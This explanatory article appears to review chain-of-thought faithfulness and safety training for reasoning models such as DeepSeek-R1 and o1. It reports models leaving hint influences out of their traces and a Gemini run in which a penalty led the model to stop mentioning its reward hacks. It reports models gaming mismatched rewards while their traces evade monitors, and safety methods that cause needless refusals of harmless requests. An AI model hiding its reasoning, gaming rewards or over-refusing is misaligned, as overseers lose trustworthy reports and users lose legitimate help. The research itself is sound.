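$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose trace admits the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Chen and colleagues also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives their faithfulness scores as 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By this measure, both models usually left the hint's influence out of their reasoning. Unfaithful traces were longer on average than faithful ones, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

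### Newer tests of R1

These rates describe models from early 2025, and later work casts doubt on the figure for R1. Young tested R1 and 11 other open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six categories of hint. R1 switched to the hinted option in 41.2% of the hinted runs and acknowledged the hint in its trace in 74.8% of those runs. That is nearly twice the acknowledgment rate Chen and colleagues reported.

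Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of admitting a hint. The measured rate depends heavily on that definition. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as a mention of the expert's belief, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models. That method put R1's rate of admitting hints at 94.8%.

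In 2026, Redwood Research repeated Anthropic's test on 30 models and could not reproduce the R1 results either. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported. Its traces appeared much more faithful when Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, but the faithfulness rate was close to the original 39% when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same traces.

The judges disagreed, for example, on a question about how to treat a patient who refuses insulin. R1 reasoned at length that she was competent and had the right to refuse, then chose the hinted option of asking a court to appoint a guardian. Opus 4.8 judged that R1 admitted in its reasoning that it relied on the hint, and Claude 3 Opus judged that it did not. Redwood Research had no human labels to show which judge was right more often, so the 39% should not be taken as a fixed property of R1. Even by Young's figure of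 74.8%, though, R1 failed to admit the hint in about a quarter of cases.

Models also acknowledge some kinds of hints more often than others. In their traces, Young's 12 models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that involved unauthorized access, but only 35.5% of those that referred to the model's supposed earlier answer. In Redwood Research's tests, all 30 models were more likely to acknowledge wrong hints than right ones. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high acknowledgment rate on misleading hints may therefore be a poor guide to how openly R1 reports influences that help it.

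Newer models are not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9% of the hints it followed in Young's test, while ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged only 39.7%. Redwood Research found that the newest GPT-5.6 models often follow incorrect hints but rarely mention them. But those models show only summaries of their reasoning, so the full traces may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out.

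*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention cues that influenced their answers significantly more often than ordinary chat models do. It suggests that rule-based rewards encourage this, but that is only a hypothesis, since developers had published little about how they trained many of these models.

A hint that appears in the trace may still be missing from the answer. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both the trace and the answer for words related to the hint. The table combines the results of the two papers, which used slightly different sets of cases, as percentages of influenced responses.

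| Model | Hint words in the trace | Hint words in the answer | Hint words only in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 72.5 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 | 92.5 |

V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful traces of the 12 models, but its answers almost never mentioned the hint. Someone who read only the answers would learn far more about the hint's influence from R1's. The word counts are approximate because a long trace may contain listed words, such as "source" or "evaluation", for unrelated reasons.

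Hints in the prompt test whether a trace reports an outside influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instead inserted sentences into the trace itself. One was an instruction to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning changed the models' answers, but the models' later explanations did not mention it.

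### Harmless traces and faithful traces

Harmlessness depends on what a trace contains, while faithfulness depends on how the trace relates to the process that produced the answer. A trace can have either property, both or neither, as these invented examples show.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | R1 writes that a leaked answer key gives B, and chooses B for that reason. | R1 chooses B because of the leaked key, but writes only a medical argument for B. |
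| **Harmful** | R1 works out a poison recipe and uses it in its answer. | R1 writes out the recipe and claims the user is a chemist, when a jailbreak is what persuaded it to help. |

The safety reward model in R1's final stage could in principle detect a harmful recipe, because the recipe is in the text, but it could not detect whether the reasoning was faithful. A model that had never seen the answer key could write the same medical argument, word for word, and the argument would then be faithful. Researchers can detect the difference only by comparing the model's behavior with and without the hint, and a reward model that scores one response at a time does not make that comparison.

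A low rate of harmful or misleading traces does not by itself show that the traces are useful. An empty trace is harmless and contains no false claims about how the model reached its answer, but it also gives the reader no information.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful. The evaluation group METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the hint studies set too strict a standard. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it, but complex misbehavior, such as planning sabotage, probably requires written reasoning. METR therefore gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve unaided, with clues that ranged from trivial to ones that took several steps to decipher.

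METR examined 21,272 responses involving clues that were too hard to use without written reasoning, and found only three in which the model may have neither shown its working nor mentioned the clue. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues and judge whether the model had used one. Across all the clues, o3 detected 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it had not.

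METR did not test R1, and the special prompts it used to make the models rely on the clues may also have made them more likely to disclose that they did. If the finding extends to R1, a trace should usually show the reasoning behind a complicated attack plan, even if it misstates why R1 agreed to help. A memorized political statement requires no such reasoning, and R1 can produce one after an empty trace.

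## Safety training that grades the reasoning, and safety training that does not

Four months before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI handled potentially harmful reasoning differently, by keeping safety rewards off the reasoning trace and hiding the trace from users. By 2026, Anthropic and Google also treated rewards that reach the reasoning as something to avoid. Researchers who work on open models have mostly trained them instead to write safe traces or to refuse before writing one.

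### OpenAI's policy for o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, and announced that users would not see the raw reasoning trace. The company wanted to keep the option of monitoring the trace. OpenAI argued that if a trace is faithful and legible, people can read it to learn how the model reached its answer, and might one day search traces for signs that a model is manipulating a user. This requires the model to be free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI concluded that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought".

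Without safety training that grades the reasoning, a trace may contain text that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI hid the trace partly because it did not want users to read such text directly. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Published traces are useful to rivals because a model can learn to reason by imitating them, as DeepSeek's small models did with R1's data.

OpenAI acknowledged that users lose something when they can't see o1's reasoning. To partly make up for this, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from that reasoning in its answer, and it showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning.

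Like OpenAI, DeepSeek did not score its model's reasoning trace on user preferences, but it did apply its safety rules to R1's trace. DeepSeek left out helpfulness scores to avoid interfering with the reasoning, whereas OpenAI wanted to preserve the trace as evidence about the model.

OpenAI also reported in its announcement that building its policies into a model's reasoning was an effective way to teach the model good behavior. This seemed to contradict OpenAI's promise not to train policy compliance onto the reasoning trace. OpenAI described the method three months later.

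### Deliberative alignment

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method called deliberative alignment. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) contrasts it with earlier safety training, in which developers use written rules only to label examples. The model never reads the rules and has to infer them from the labels. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the rules and practices reasoning about them.

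OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives this model prompts sorted by safety category and puts the rules for that category in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The model then writes reasoning traces that refer to the rules, each followed by an answer. A judge, another language model with access to the rules, scores these examples, and OpenAI discards the low-scoring ones.

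Next, OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. Because the model must produce reasoning that refers to rules it can no longer see, it learns to recall them. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning, with the same judge supplying a reward on safety prompts. People don't have to label traces or answers at any step, whereas DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 labelled responses.

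OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how to take payments for a pornographic website that the police can't trace. In the trace, o1 decodes the message, identifies the code as an attempt to get around its rules, and considers the rule against helping people break the law. It then refuses in one sentence. The trace restates the request but contains no advice on how to carry it out.

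During filtering, the judge assesses each example's prompt, trace and answer together. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a study of the method on open models, also gives its filtering judge all three. During reinforcement learning, however, OpenAI withholds the trace from the judge to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, likewise describes the judge at this stage as scoring the model's responses against the rules.

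OpenAI therefore trains policy reasoning into the trace, but by imitation. This matters because filtering selects examples once, while reinforcement learning does so repeatedly. Suppose that 2% of the generated traces hide a bad motive behind pleasant wording, and that the judge accepts all of these but only half of the others. Filtering raises the share of disguised traces to about 4%. If the model then trained on the accepted traces and wrote new ones, and the judge kept accepting traces at the same rates, the share would reach about 95% after the tenth round. Real reinforcement learning updates are smaller and less regular, but there are many more of them.

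Training a model to imitate reasoning traces still shapes how it writes its own. A reader commenting on a Redwood Research article argued that fine-tuning in general may teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the model would otherwise have reasoned openly about bad intentions. A deliberative alignment trace that cites the right rule could be real deliberation or a learned formula.

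OpenAI reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing jailbroken requests and answering harmless ones. Earlier safety training had often improved one at the expense of the other. The jailbreak test took forbidden requests from StrongREJECT and measured how safely each model responded to the 10% of jailbreaks that worked best on each request. The harmless requests came from XSTest. However, o1 also differed from the older models in its ability to reason at length, so the comparison does not show how much the training method contributed.

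### What the laboratories state in 2026

OpenAI's original argument has since become common among the leading American laboratories. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, is about how well a reader of the trace can tell what a model is doing. It calls this monitorability promising but possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it, but does not call for a ban on grading traces.

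OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. The company therefore had a practical reason to keep rewards from depending on the trace, but it did not always succeed.

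According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system that scans training runs for graders with access to reasoning traces, and discovered that some of the models grading its recent reinforcement learning runs had mistakenly been given that access. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses, though it is unclear whether that is a share of all the reinforcement learning or only of one portion.

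If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research guesses it could have, that 1.5% means the grader scored responses totalling 150 billion tokens. R1's safety reward model scored perhaps 37,000 responses at most, or about 53 million tokens if they were as long as the general samples in Dev3's fine-tuning set. OpenAI's accident may therefore have exposed thousands of times more text to a grader than DeepSeek's deliberate design did. But a grader that can read a trace may give it little weight, while DeepSeek used the safety reward model specifically to find harmful content in traces.

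Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that graders could see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It treats this as a failure of procedure, but adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitorability, so avoiding rewards based on the reasoning was not one of the company's highest priorities.

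Google has the clearest public rule. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. To support this rule, they describe a training run in which such a penalty was applied by accident and concealment then increased. According to Google's safety documentation, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. The rule covers penalties, so it leaves open whether other rewards at Google ever depend on the reasoning.

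All three companies have disclosed training in which graders or penalties reached the reasoning by mistake. A company with a stated policy of not grading traces also needs a way to check that its training runs follow it, and outsiders mostly have to trust the company's account. DeepSeek at least disclosed its decision to grade R1's traces for safety when it released the model.

### Teaching open models to write safe traces

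Researchers who work with downloadable models cannot rely on hiding the reasoning trace, because whoever runs the model can read it. Many of them have adapted the fine-tuning half of deliberative alignment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to collect harmful requests, pair each with detailed reasoning and a clear refusal, and train the model to imitate both.

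*SafeChain* supplied a training set of 40,000 examples. Its researchers had R1-70B write several responses to each prompt and used the safety classifier Llama-Guard to keep only the prompts that reliably got safe responses. RealSafe-R1 (2025) used 15,000 traces that R1 itself wrote under instructions to refuse harmful requests. R1's traces resemble what the smaller R1 models already write, so training on them should disturb the models' reasoning less, and the researchers report that the models kept their reasoning ability. STAR-1 (2025) needed only 1,000 carefully selected examples, and its researchers report an average loss of 1.1% on reasoning tests.

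Reasoning-to-Defend (R2D) intervenes more directly by training a model to evaluate its own safety at each reasoning step and label the step as safe, unsafe or in need of reconsideration. A reader would see these labels in the trace.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take another approach, PreSafe, in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They observed that three of DeepSeek's small R1 models were much safer with reasoning switched off, so they wanted the model to decide whether to refuse before it began to reason.

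To train this decision, they give requests to a safe model, such as the same model with its reasoning switched off, and record whether it refuses. They then train a small classifier to predict these refusals from the request alone. They can use the classifier to estimate the probability of refusal for many more requests without running the safe model on them.

During fine-tuning, a temporary extra layer reads the reasoning model's internal activity on the request, before the first word of the trace, and tries to predict the classifier's probability. The training loss, which measures the model's errors, has two parts:

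$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PreSafe}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The first term trains the model to imitate target responses, which give reasoning and an answer to a harmless request and immediately refuse a harmful one. The second term measures the gap between the extra layer's prediction and the classifier's probability, and $\lambda$ sets this term's weight. To reduce the gap, the model has to represent a request's danger clearly in its internal activity. The researchers remove the extra layer after training.

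The study used about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests, all generated with GPT-5. The table gives the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. An attack counts as successful if the model does not refuse. The last column describes scores on AIME 2024, on a larger mathematics set and on GPQA.

| Training | Attacks that succeed, StrongReject (%) | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning scores |
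|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 64.4 | 4.0 | Baseline |
| SafeChain | 45.2 | 48.0 | 9.6 | About the same |
| R2D | 16.3 | 65.0 | 38.2 | Lower on all three |
| PreSafe | 5.4 | 18.8 | 11.4 | About the same |

R2D changed the reasoning most and had the worst side effects. It lowered the scores on every reasoning test, and the model refused more than a third of harmless requests. It also gave no protection on WildJailbreak, where the harmful requests are disguised. SafeChain had small side effects and improved safety only moderately. PreSafe had the best safety results, but it nearly tripled the rate of needless refusals.

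Chen and colleagues may have understated how well SafeChain did. If 45.2% of StrongReject attacks succeed, the model refuses 54.8%, but elsewhere the researchers give its refusal rate as 45.2%. They seem to have also used attack success rates as refusal rates for the other models trained on SafeChain, which lowers the combined scores calculated from those rates for five of the six models. PreSafe would still rank well ahead with corrected scores.

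When PreSafe was tested without the extra layer, the model only learned to imitate the target responses. The attack success rate was 11.2% on StrongReject and 53.6% on WildJailbreak. For plain requests, most of the gain came from training the model to refuse at once. The extra layer helped mainly against jailbreaks, although GPT-5 had written the training requests in various attack styles, which may have resembled some of the test prompts.

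PreSafe doesn't directly train how the model words its reasoning about a dangerous request, because the model is supposed to refuse without reasoning. Like response D in the poison example, such a refusal has no trace that could leak a recipe, but also none that could show a reader why the model refused. When a jailbreak keeps the model from refusing at the start, the reasoning that follows has had no safety training of its own.

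### What long reasoning does to an ordinary assistant

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, AAAI 2026) provides some support for the observation behind PreSafe. It compares chat models with reasoning models that other developers made by fine-tuning those chat models on reasoning traces. The two safety columns show the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

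| Chat model | Reasoning model | IF-Eval | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | OpenThinker-7B | 67.8 → 34.2 | 95.2 → 37.3 | 10.7 → 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | OpenThinker-32B | 77.3 → 54.2 | 95.0 → 46.0 | 13.3 → 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | s1.1-32B | 77.3 → 37.3 | 95.0 → 49.4 | 13.3 → 4.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | R1-70B | 89.8 → 76.9 | 95.6 → 89.2 | 19.5 → 28.3 |

All four reasoning models followed instructions less well than the chat models they came from, and all refused fewer direct harmful requests. In one case, R1-70B interpreted the request correctly and planned a suitable answer, but then broke a formatting rule by adding the word "the" to the required last sentence. R1-70B's safety declined the least, and it became more resistant to jailbreaks, possibly because DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included general tasks as well as reasoning problems.

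These results suggest why DeepSeek might have wanted a final stage for helpfulness and harmlessness, since training for long reasoning can damage both. They can't show what reinforcement learning did to R1, because Zhao and colleagues would have needed intermediate versions of the model that DeepSeek never released.

Zhao and colleagues propose adaptive reasoning as a remedy, in which a model reasons only as much as the task needs. They tested several fixed amounts of reasoning. In one mode, they closed the reasoning section immediately, so the model had to answer without a trace. In another, GPT-4o condensed the model's trace, and the model wrote its answer from the shorter version. The table shows the effects on R1-70B, and its last two columns give the percentage of harmful requests refused. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

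| Mode | MMLU-Pro | IF-Eval | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 71.6 | 75.6 | 89.2 | 28.3 |
| No trace | 41.2 | 63.2 | 99.2 | 89.1 |
| Condensed trace | 63.1 | 70.8 | 93.5 | 31.0 |

Without a reasoning trace, R1-70B refused more than three times as many jailbreaks, but its MMLU-Pro score fell by 30 points. With a condensed trace, it was only slightly safer and scored lower on both ability tests. Other models did better with condensed traces. The MMLU-Pro score of s1.1-32B rose from 43.8 to 69.6, though GPT-4o may have corrected some of the model's reasoning while shortening it.

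Reasoning causes only part of the lost safety. OpenThinker-7B refused 37.3% of the StrongReject requests with reasoning on and 79.8% with it off, so switching it off recovered about three quarters of the refusals lost relative to its chat model. For s1.1-32B, switching reasoning off recovered only about a third. The remaining loss must come from changes that fine-tuning made to the models. Chen and colleagues' claim that safety declines only when reasoning is on may hold for the R1 models they examined, but it does not hold for these two.

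A safe trace does not guarantee a safe answer. Zhao and colleagues classified R1-70B's traces and answers separately on WildJailbreak, and found that 79% of answers were unsafe after an unsafe trace, compared with 43% after a safe one. Training a model to write safer traces could make its answers safer if the trace guides the answer, but a developer would have to check both the traces and the answers.

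### The designs side by side

The table shows which text each of the main designs trains on or grades for safety. In the fine-tuning methods listed, the model learns by imitation, and no reward depends on the reasoning trace.

| Design | What reads the trace | What the training grades or teaches | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The safety reward model, on safety prompts | Safety of the whole response; helpfulness of the final summary | The full trace |
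| Deliberative alignment (o1) | The judge during filtering, but not during reinforcement learning | Imitation of filtered traces, then a reward for the answer | A summary |
| SafeChain | A safety classifier that selects examples | Imitation of safe traces and answers | The full trace |
| R2D | The model itself, at each step | Imitation of traces with safety verdicts | The full trace, with verdicts |
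| PreSafe | Nothing; a classifier reads the request | An early decision to refuse or reason | The full trace, or a refusal without one |

Deliberative alignment and SafeChain differ on whether to hide the reasoning trace, but both use selected examples to teach a model what safe reasoning looks like. DeepSeek instead gives the model a reward that depends directly on whether another model rates its reasoning as safe.

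### Whether published reasoning has to be graded

The argument for DeepSeek's choice is that users can read the trace. If R1 writes a poison recipe in its trace and then refuses, the user still has the recipe. A developer would not exempt half of an answer from its safety rules, so exempting a trace shown on the same screen seems arbitrary. In DeepSeek's HarmBench results, R1's pass rate fell from 58% to 35% when the trace counted, which shows that the problem is real.

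Someone has to control what users see, but this can be done without a reward. In its March 2025 account of monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior, OpenAI acknowledges that unrestricted traces may be unfit to show users and suggests that a separate model could summarize or clean them up. The original trace would remain available for monitoring, and the model that wrote it would not be rewarded for making it look acceptable.

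Mistakes also do less harm in a filter that only hides reasoning traces from users than in a safety reward model. The best filter in the tests by Wu and colleagues missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of safe ones. Suppose a service produces a million traces and 1% are unsafe. The filter would catch 8,630 unsafe traces and wrongly flag about 156,000 safe ones, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. That would be intolerable if each flag blocked the answer, but if it only hid the trace, most users would still get what they asked for. A similar mistake by a safety reward model changes the weights of the model being trained, so it can affect later responses to everyone.

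The filter would still let 1,370 harmful traces through. It would also have to process each whole trace before the user could see any of it, and the delay would take away the appeal of watching the model work. A service can avoid both problems by showing a summary instead, but summaries leave things out, and users can't check them against the original.

Companies have combined these options differently. Anthropic (2025) explains in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that a smaller model summarized only the longest traces, about 5% of them, and users could read the rest in full. This does more to shorten the display than to protect anyone, because a short trace can contain dangerous instructions.

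Hiding the trace gives the most protection in theory, but it hurts people who depend on the reasoning. When Google withdrew Gemini's detailed reasoning from AI Studio, its tool for developers, users complained at length on the company's forum. One user in the thread *Massive Regression* claimed to have found many ways to trick the model into revealing the raw trace. A determined attacker can therefore still get the hidden reasoning, while ordinary users lose the chance to spot mistakes in it. Independent researchers also lose access, as the hint tests of GPT-5.6 showed.

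OpenAI runs its models on its own computers and decides which outputs users see, but anyone can download R1 and run it without DeepSeek's filter. A developer that publishes weights must therefore rely on training to make the reasoning trace safe.

This is the best argument for grading R1's reasoning, but it also supports using SafeChain or PreSafe, which change the weights without rewarding the model for traces that look safe. None of these protections is permanent, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model again, as Perplexity did to remove the political censorship from R1-70B.

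Rewarding only the answer still shapes the reasoning that comes before it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small models trained to solve puzzles, mentions a more radical proposal to use one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer. A developer could then train the second model to be polite and harmless without changing the first model's weights, but would still have to decide whether to show users the first model's reasoning.

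## What happens to reasoning under training pressure

DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning traces for safety, which could have taught the model to leave things out of them. It scored only the final summary for helpfulness, but this could also have changed the traces, because each response's advantage applies to all of its tokens, including those in the trace. DeepSeek has not published the comparisons that would measure either effect in R1, so the evidence comes from other models.

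### Google's accidental penalty

The clearest figures on what a penalty can do to written reasoning come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes. In the training run, which Dragan and Popa describe, a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, accidentally reached the model's reasoning.

| Measurement | Change over the run | What the percentage refers to |
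|---|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% | Their frequency at the start |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% | Their level at the start |
| Hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All hacks at that point in the run |

The second figure suggests that cheating became more common under the penalty. The first figure measures vocabulary, but someone who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the penalty had cut cheating by more than half.

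Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that number rose by 26%, in line with the features in the solutions. At the start, its reasoning would have disclosed 888 shortcuts and left 112 unmentioned. By the end, it would have disclosed 801 of 1,260 and left 459 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while disclosed ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The vocabulary could still have fallen by 61% if, for example, the model mentioned a shortcut once where it had previously discussed it at length.

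The features in the solutions are only indirect signs of hacking, so the true increase may have been larger or smaller than 26%. Even if the number of shortcuts had stayed at 1,000, the number of unmentioned ones would have risen from 112 to 364.

In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the direct penalty caused the decline, although it comes from a single comparison and the affected run was small. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI had also found that penalizing a model based on its reasoning can make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

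### Similar accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the error that exposed reasoning to reward code in about 8% of training episodes was confined to three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The reward code sometimes included preference models. This is the closest parallel to R1's safety reward model, because in both cases a learned model scored text that included the reasoning.

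Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely. In one partly reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so it wasn't relying on a hidden meaning in the exact wording. The test can't detect anything the model left out of its reasoning, because a paraphrase leaves it out too.

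The company concedes that any frontier model may omit important information from its reasoning text. But it argues that if a subject doesn't appear there, the model probably isn't working through that subject in many successive steps, because it would have to do so without writing anything down.

Redwood Research lists two earlier incidents at Anthropic. In one, a separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In the other, Opus 4's reasoning was exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

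Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance of finding at least one affected sample is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood Research therefore also suggests an automatic test, in which a developer changes only the reasoning in a response and checks whether the reward changes.

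OpenAI did more to measure the effect of its own mistake. Redwood Research reviewed the company's investigation, which relied on two main checks. The affected graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and the models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant to see whether the mistake had changed its monitorability score and found no effect, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

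The review concludes that this evidence rules out a large and obvious effect, and removes about 80% of the additional concern that the accident had raised. It does not rule out a narrow one. Suppose that the model expressed a desire for power in one out of every 1,000 affected responses, and that the grader marked down only those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses, so the penalty would have fallen on

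$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\%$$

of the total, or 15 in a million. The model might then stop expressing the desire without any visible change in its average monitorability. Redwood Research puts the chance that the accident suppressed mentions of such goals, or of something similarly worrying, at about 3%.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning, for example to sound more confident. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties it studied, and all but one of the experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident did. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, but notes that others may change at a different speed.

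### When only the output earns a reward

DeepSeek also chose to score helpfulness on the final summary alone, which avoids direct pressure on the trace. The best controlled evidence on whether this is enough comes from *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026). Yan and Hewitt trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano with a method similar to GRPO, and in every run the reward depended only on the output.

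The researchers trained each model twice from the same starting point on each of three tasks, once with a reward that matched what the prompt called for and once with a reward that favored something different.

| Task | What the prompt called for | What the mismatched reward favored | Outputs that followed the mismatched reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 100% |
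| Judging | A fair comparison of two answers that people liked equally | A higher score for the answer from Gemini than for the one from Claude | 98% |
| Coding | A program that passes every test | A program that passes some tests and fails others | 62% |

A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then monitored the first. It read the prompt, a description of the task's real aim, and the reasoning trace, but not the output, and judged whether the first model was pursuing that aim or a different one. On average, it flagged only 18% of the responses in which the first model had followed the mismatched reward.

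One of the study's two summary scores also takes false alarms into account:

$$\text{Score} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{mismatched reward}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{correct reward})$$

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that ignores the traces and flags half of them at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average score in the study was 0.17, so the monitor did worse reading the traces than it would have by guessing. The judging task had the lowest score, at 0.02. Replacing a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.6 Luna had raised the average by only 0.12 and had not helped on the judging task.

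In their reasoning traces, the models mostly still discussed what the prompt asked for, but their outputs did what the reward favored. In the length task, a model would reason about staying within the limit and then write up to three times the limit. Grading only the output had left much of the reasoning's wording unchanged, but the reasoning no longer predicted the output. A developer who checks only whether the traces still look normal could miss this.

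Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompts while still rewarding long answers, so that prompt and reward no longer openly contradicted each other. The average score on that task still fell, from 0.32 to 0.23. But for gpt-oss-120b it rose from 0.34 to 0.51, because the model's traces listed many topics to cover, which gave the monitor a clue that a long answer would follow.

This evidence is about flawed rewards and doesn't show that an accurate reward on the output would have the same effect. The mismatched rewards were also an extreme case, because they were wrong in the same way on every prompt. In Google's comparable run, which put no direct pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts.

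Other evidence for the risk is less specific. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, the research note on small puzzle-solving models, found that the effect can occur. Yan and Hewitt cite earlier work that attributes it to one model writing both the reasoning and the graded output. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reason less openly than OpenAI's largely because they don't clearly separate thinking from answering, so training on answers affects both. It considers this more important than the accidental exposures. But the guess rests on impressions of the models, not an experiment, and the overall evidence on output-only rewards is still limited.

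### Restoring the link between reasoning and output

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy they call reward description training. A developer first runs reinforcement learning as usual and saves the outputs with their scores. Another language model then reads high- and low-scoring outputs for the same prompts and writes eight candidate descriptions of what the reward seems to favor. The developer gives each description to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and keeps the one that most raises that model's reward.

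Training then restarts from the original model. Half of the responses to each prompt are written with access to the description, but the model learns from all of them as if the description had not been provided. It therefore has to state the aim in its own reasoning. Yan and Hewitt took this idea from deliberative alignment.

The monitor then flagged 85% of the responses that followed the mismatched reward, up from 18%. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59, though it reached only 0.27 on the judging task. The models still followed the mismatched reward in 79% of their outputs, down from 87%, so the main benefit was that a reader could now see the problem. However, the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, especially on the judging task.

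The description may be as valuable as the retrained model. If it correctly states that the reward favors Gemini's answers regardless of quality, the developer can fix the reward.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a separate training stage that doesn't require a description. It increases the mutual information between the reasoning trace $C$ and the output $O$, which measures how much a reader's uncertainty about the output falls after reading the trace:

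$$I(C; O) = H(O) - H(O \mid C)$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace, and $H(O \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model answers A half the time and B the other half, and the trace always makes clear which is coming, the mutual information is one bit. If the traces before A and B look alike, it is zero.

In tests on three models whose traces had been made less informative, this recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped models without that loss and made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe behavior.

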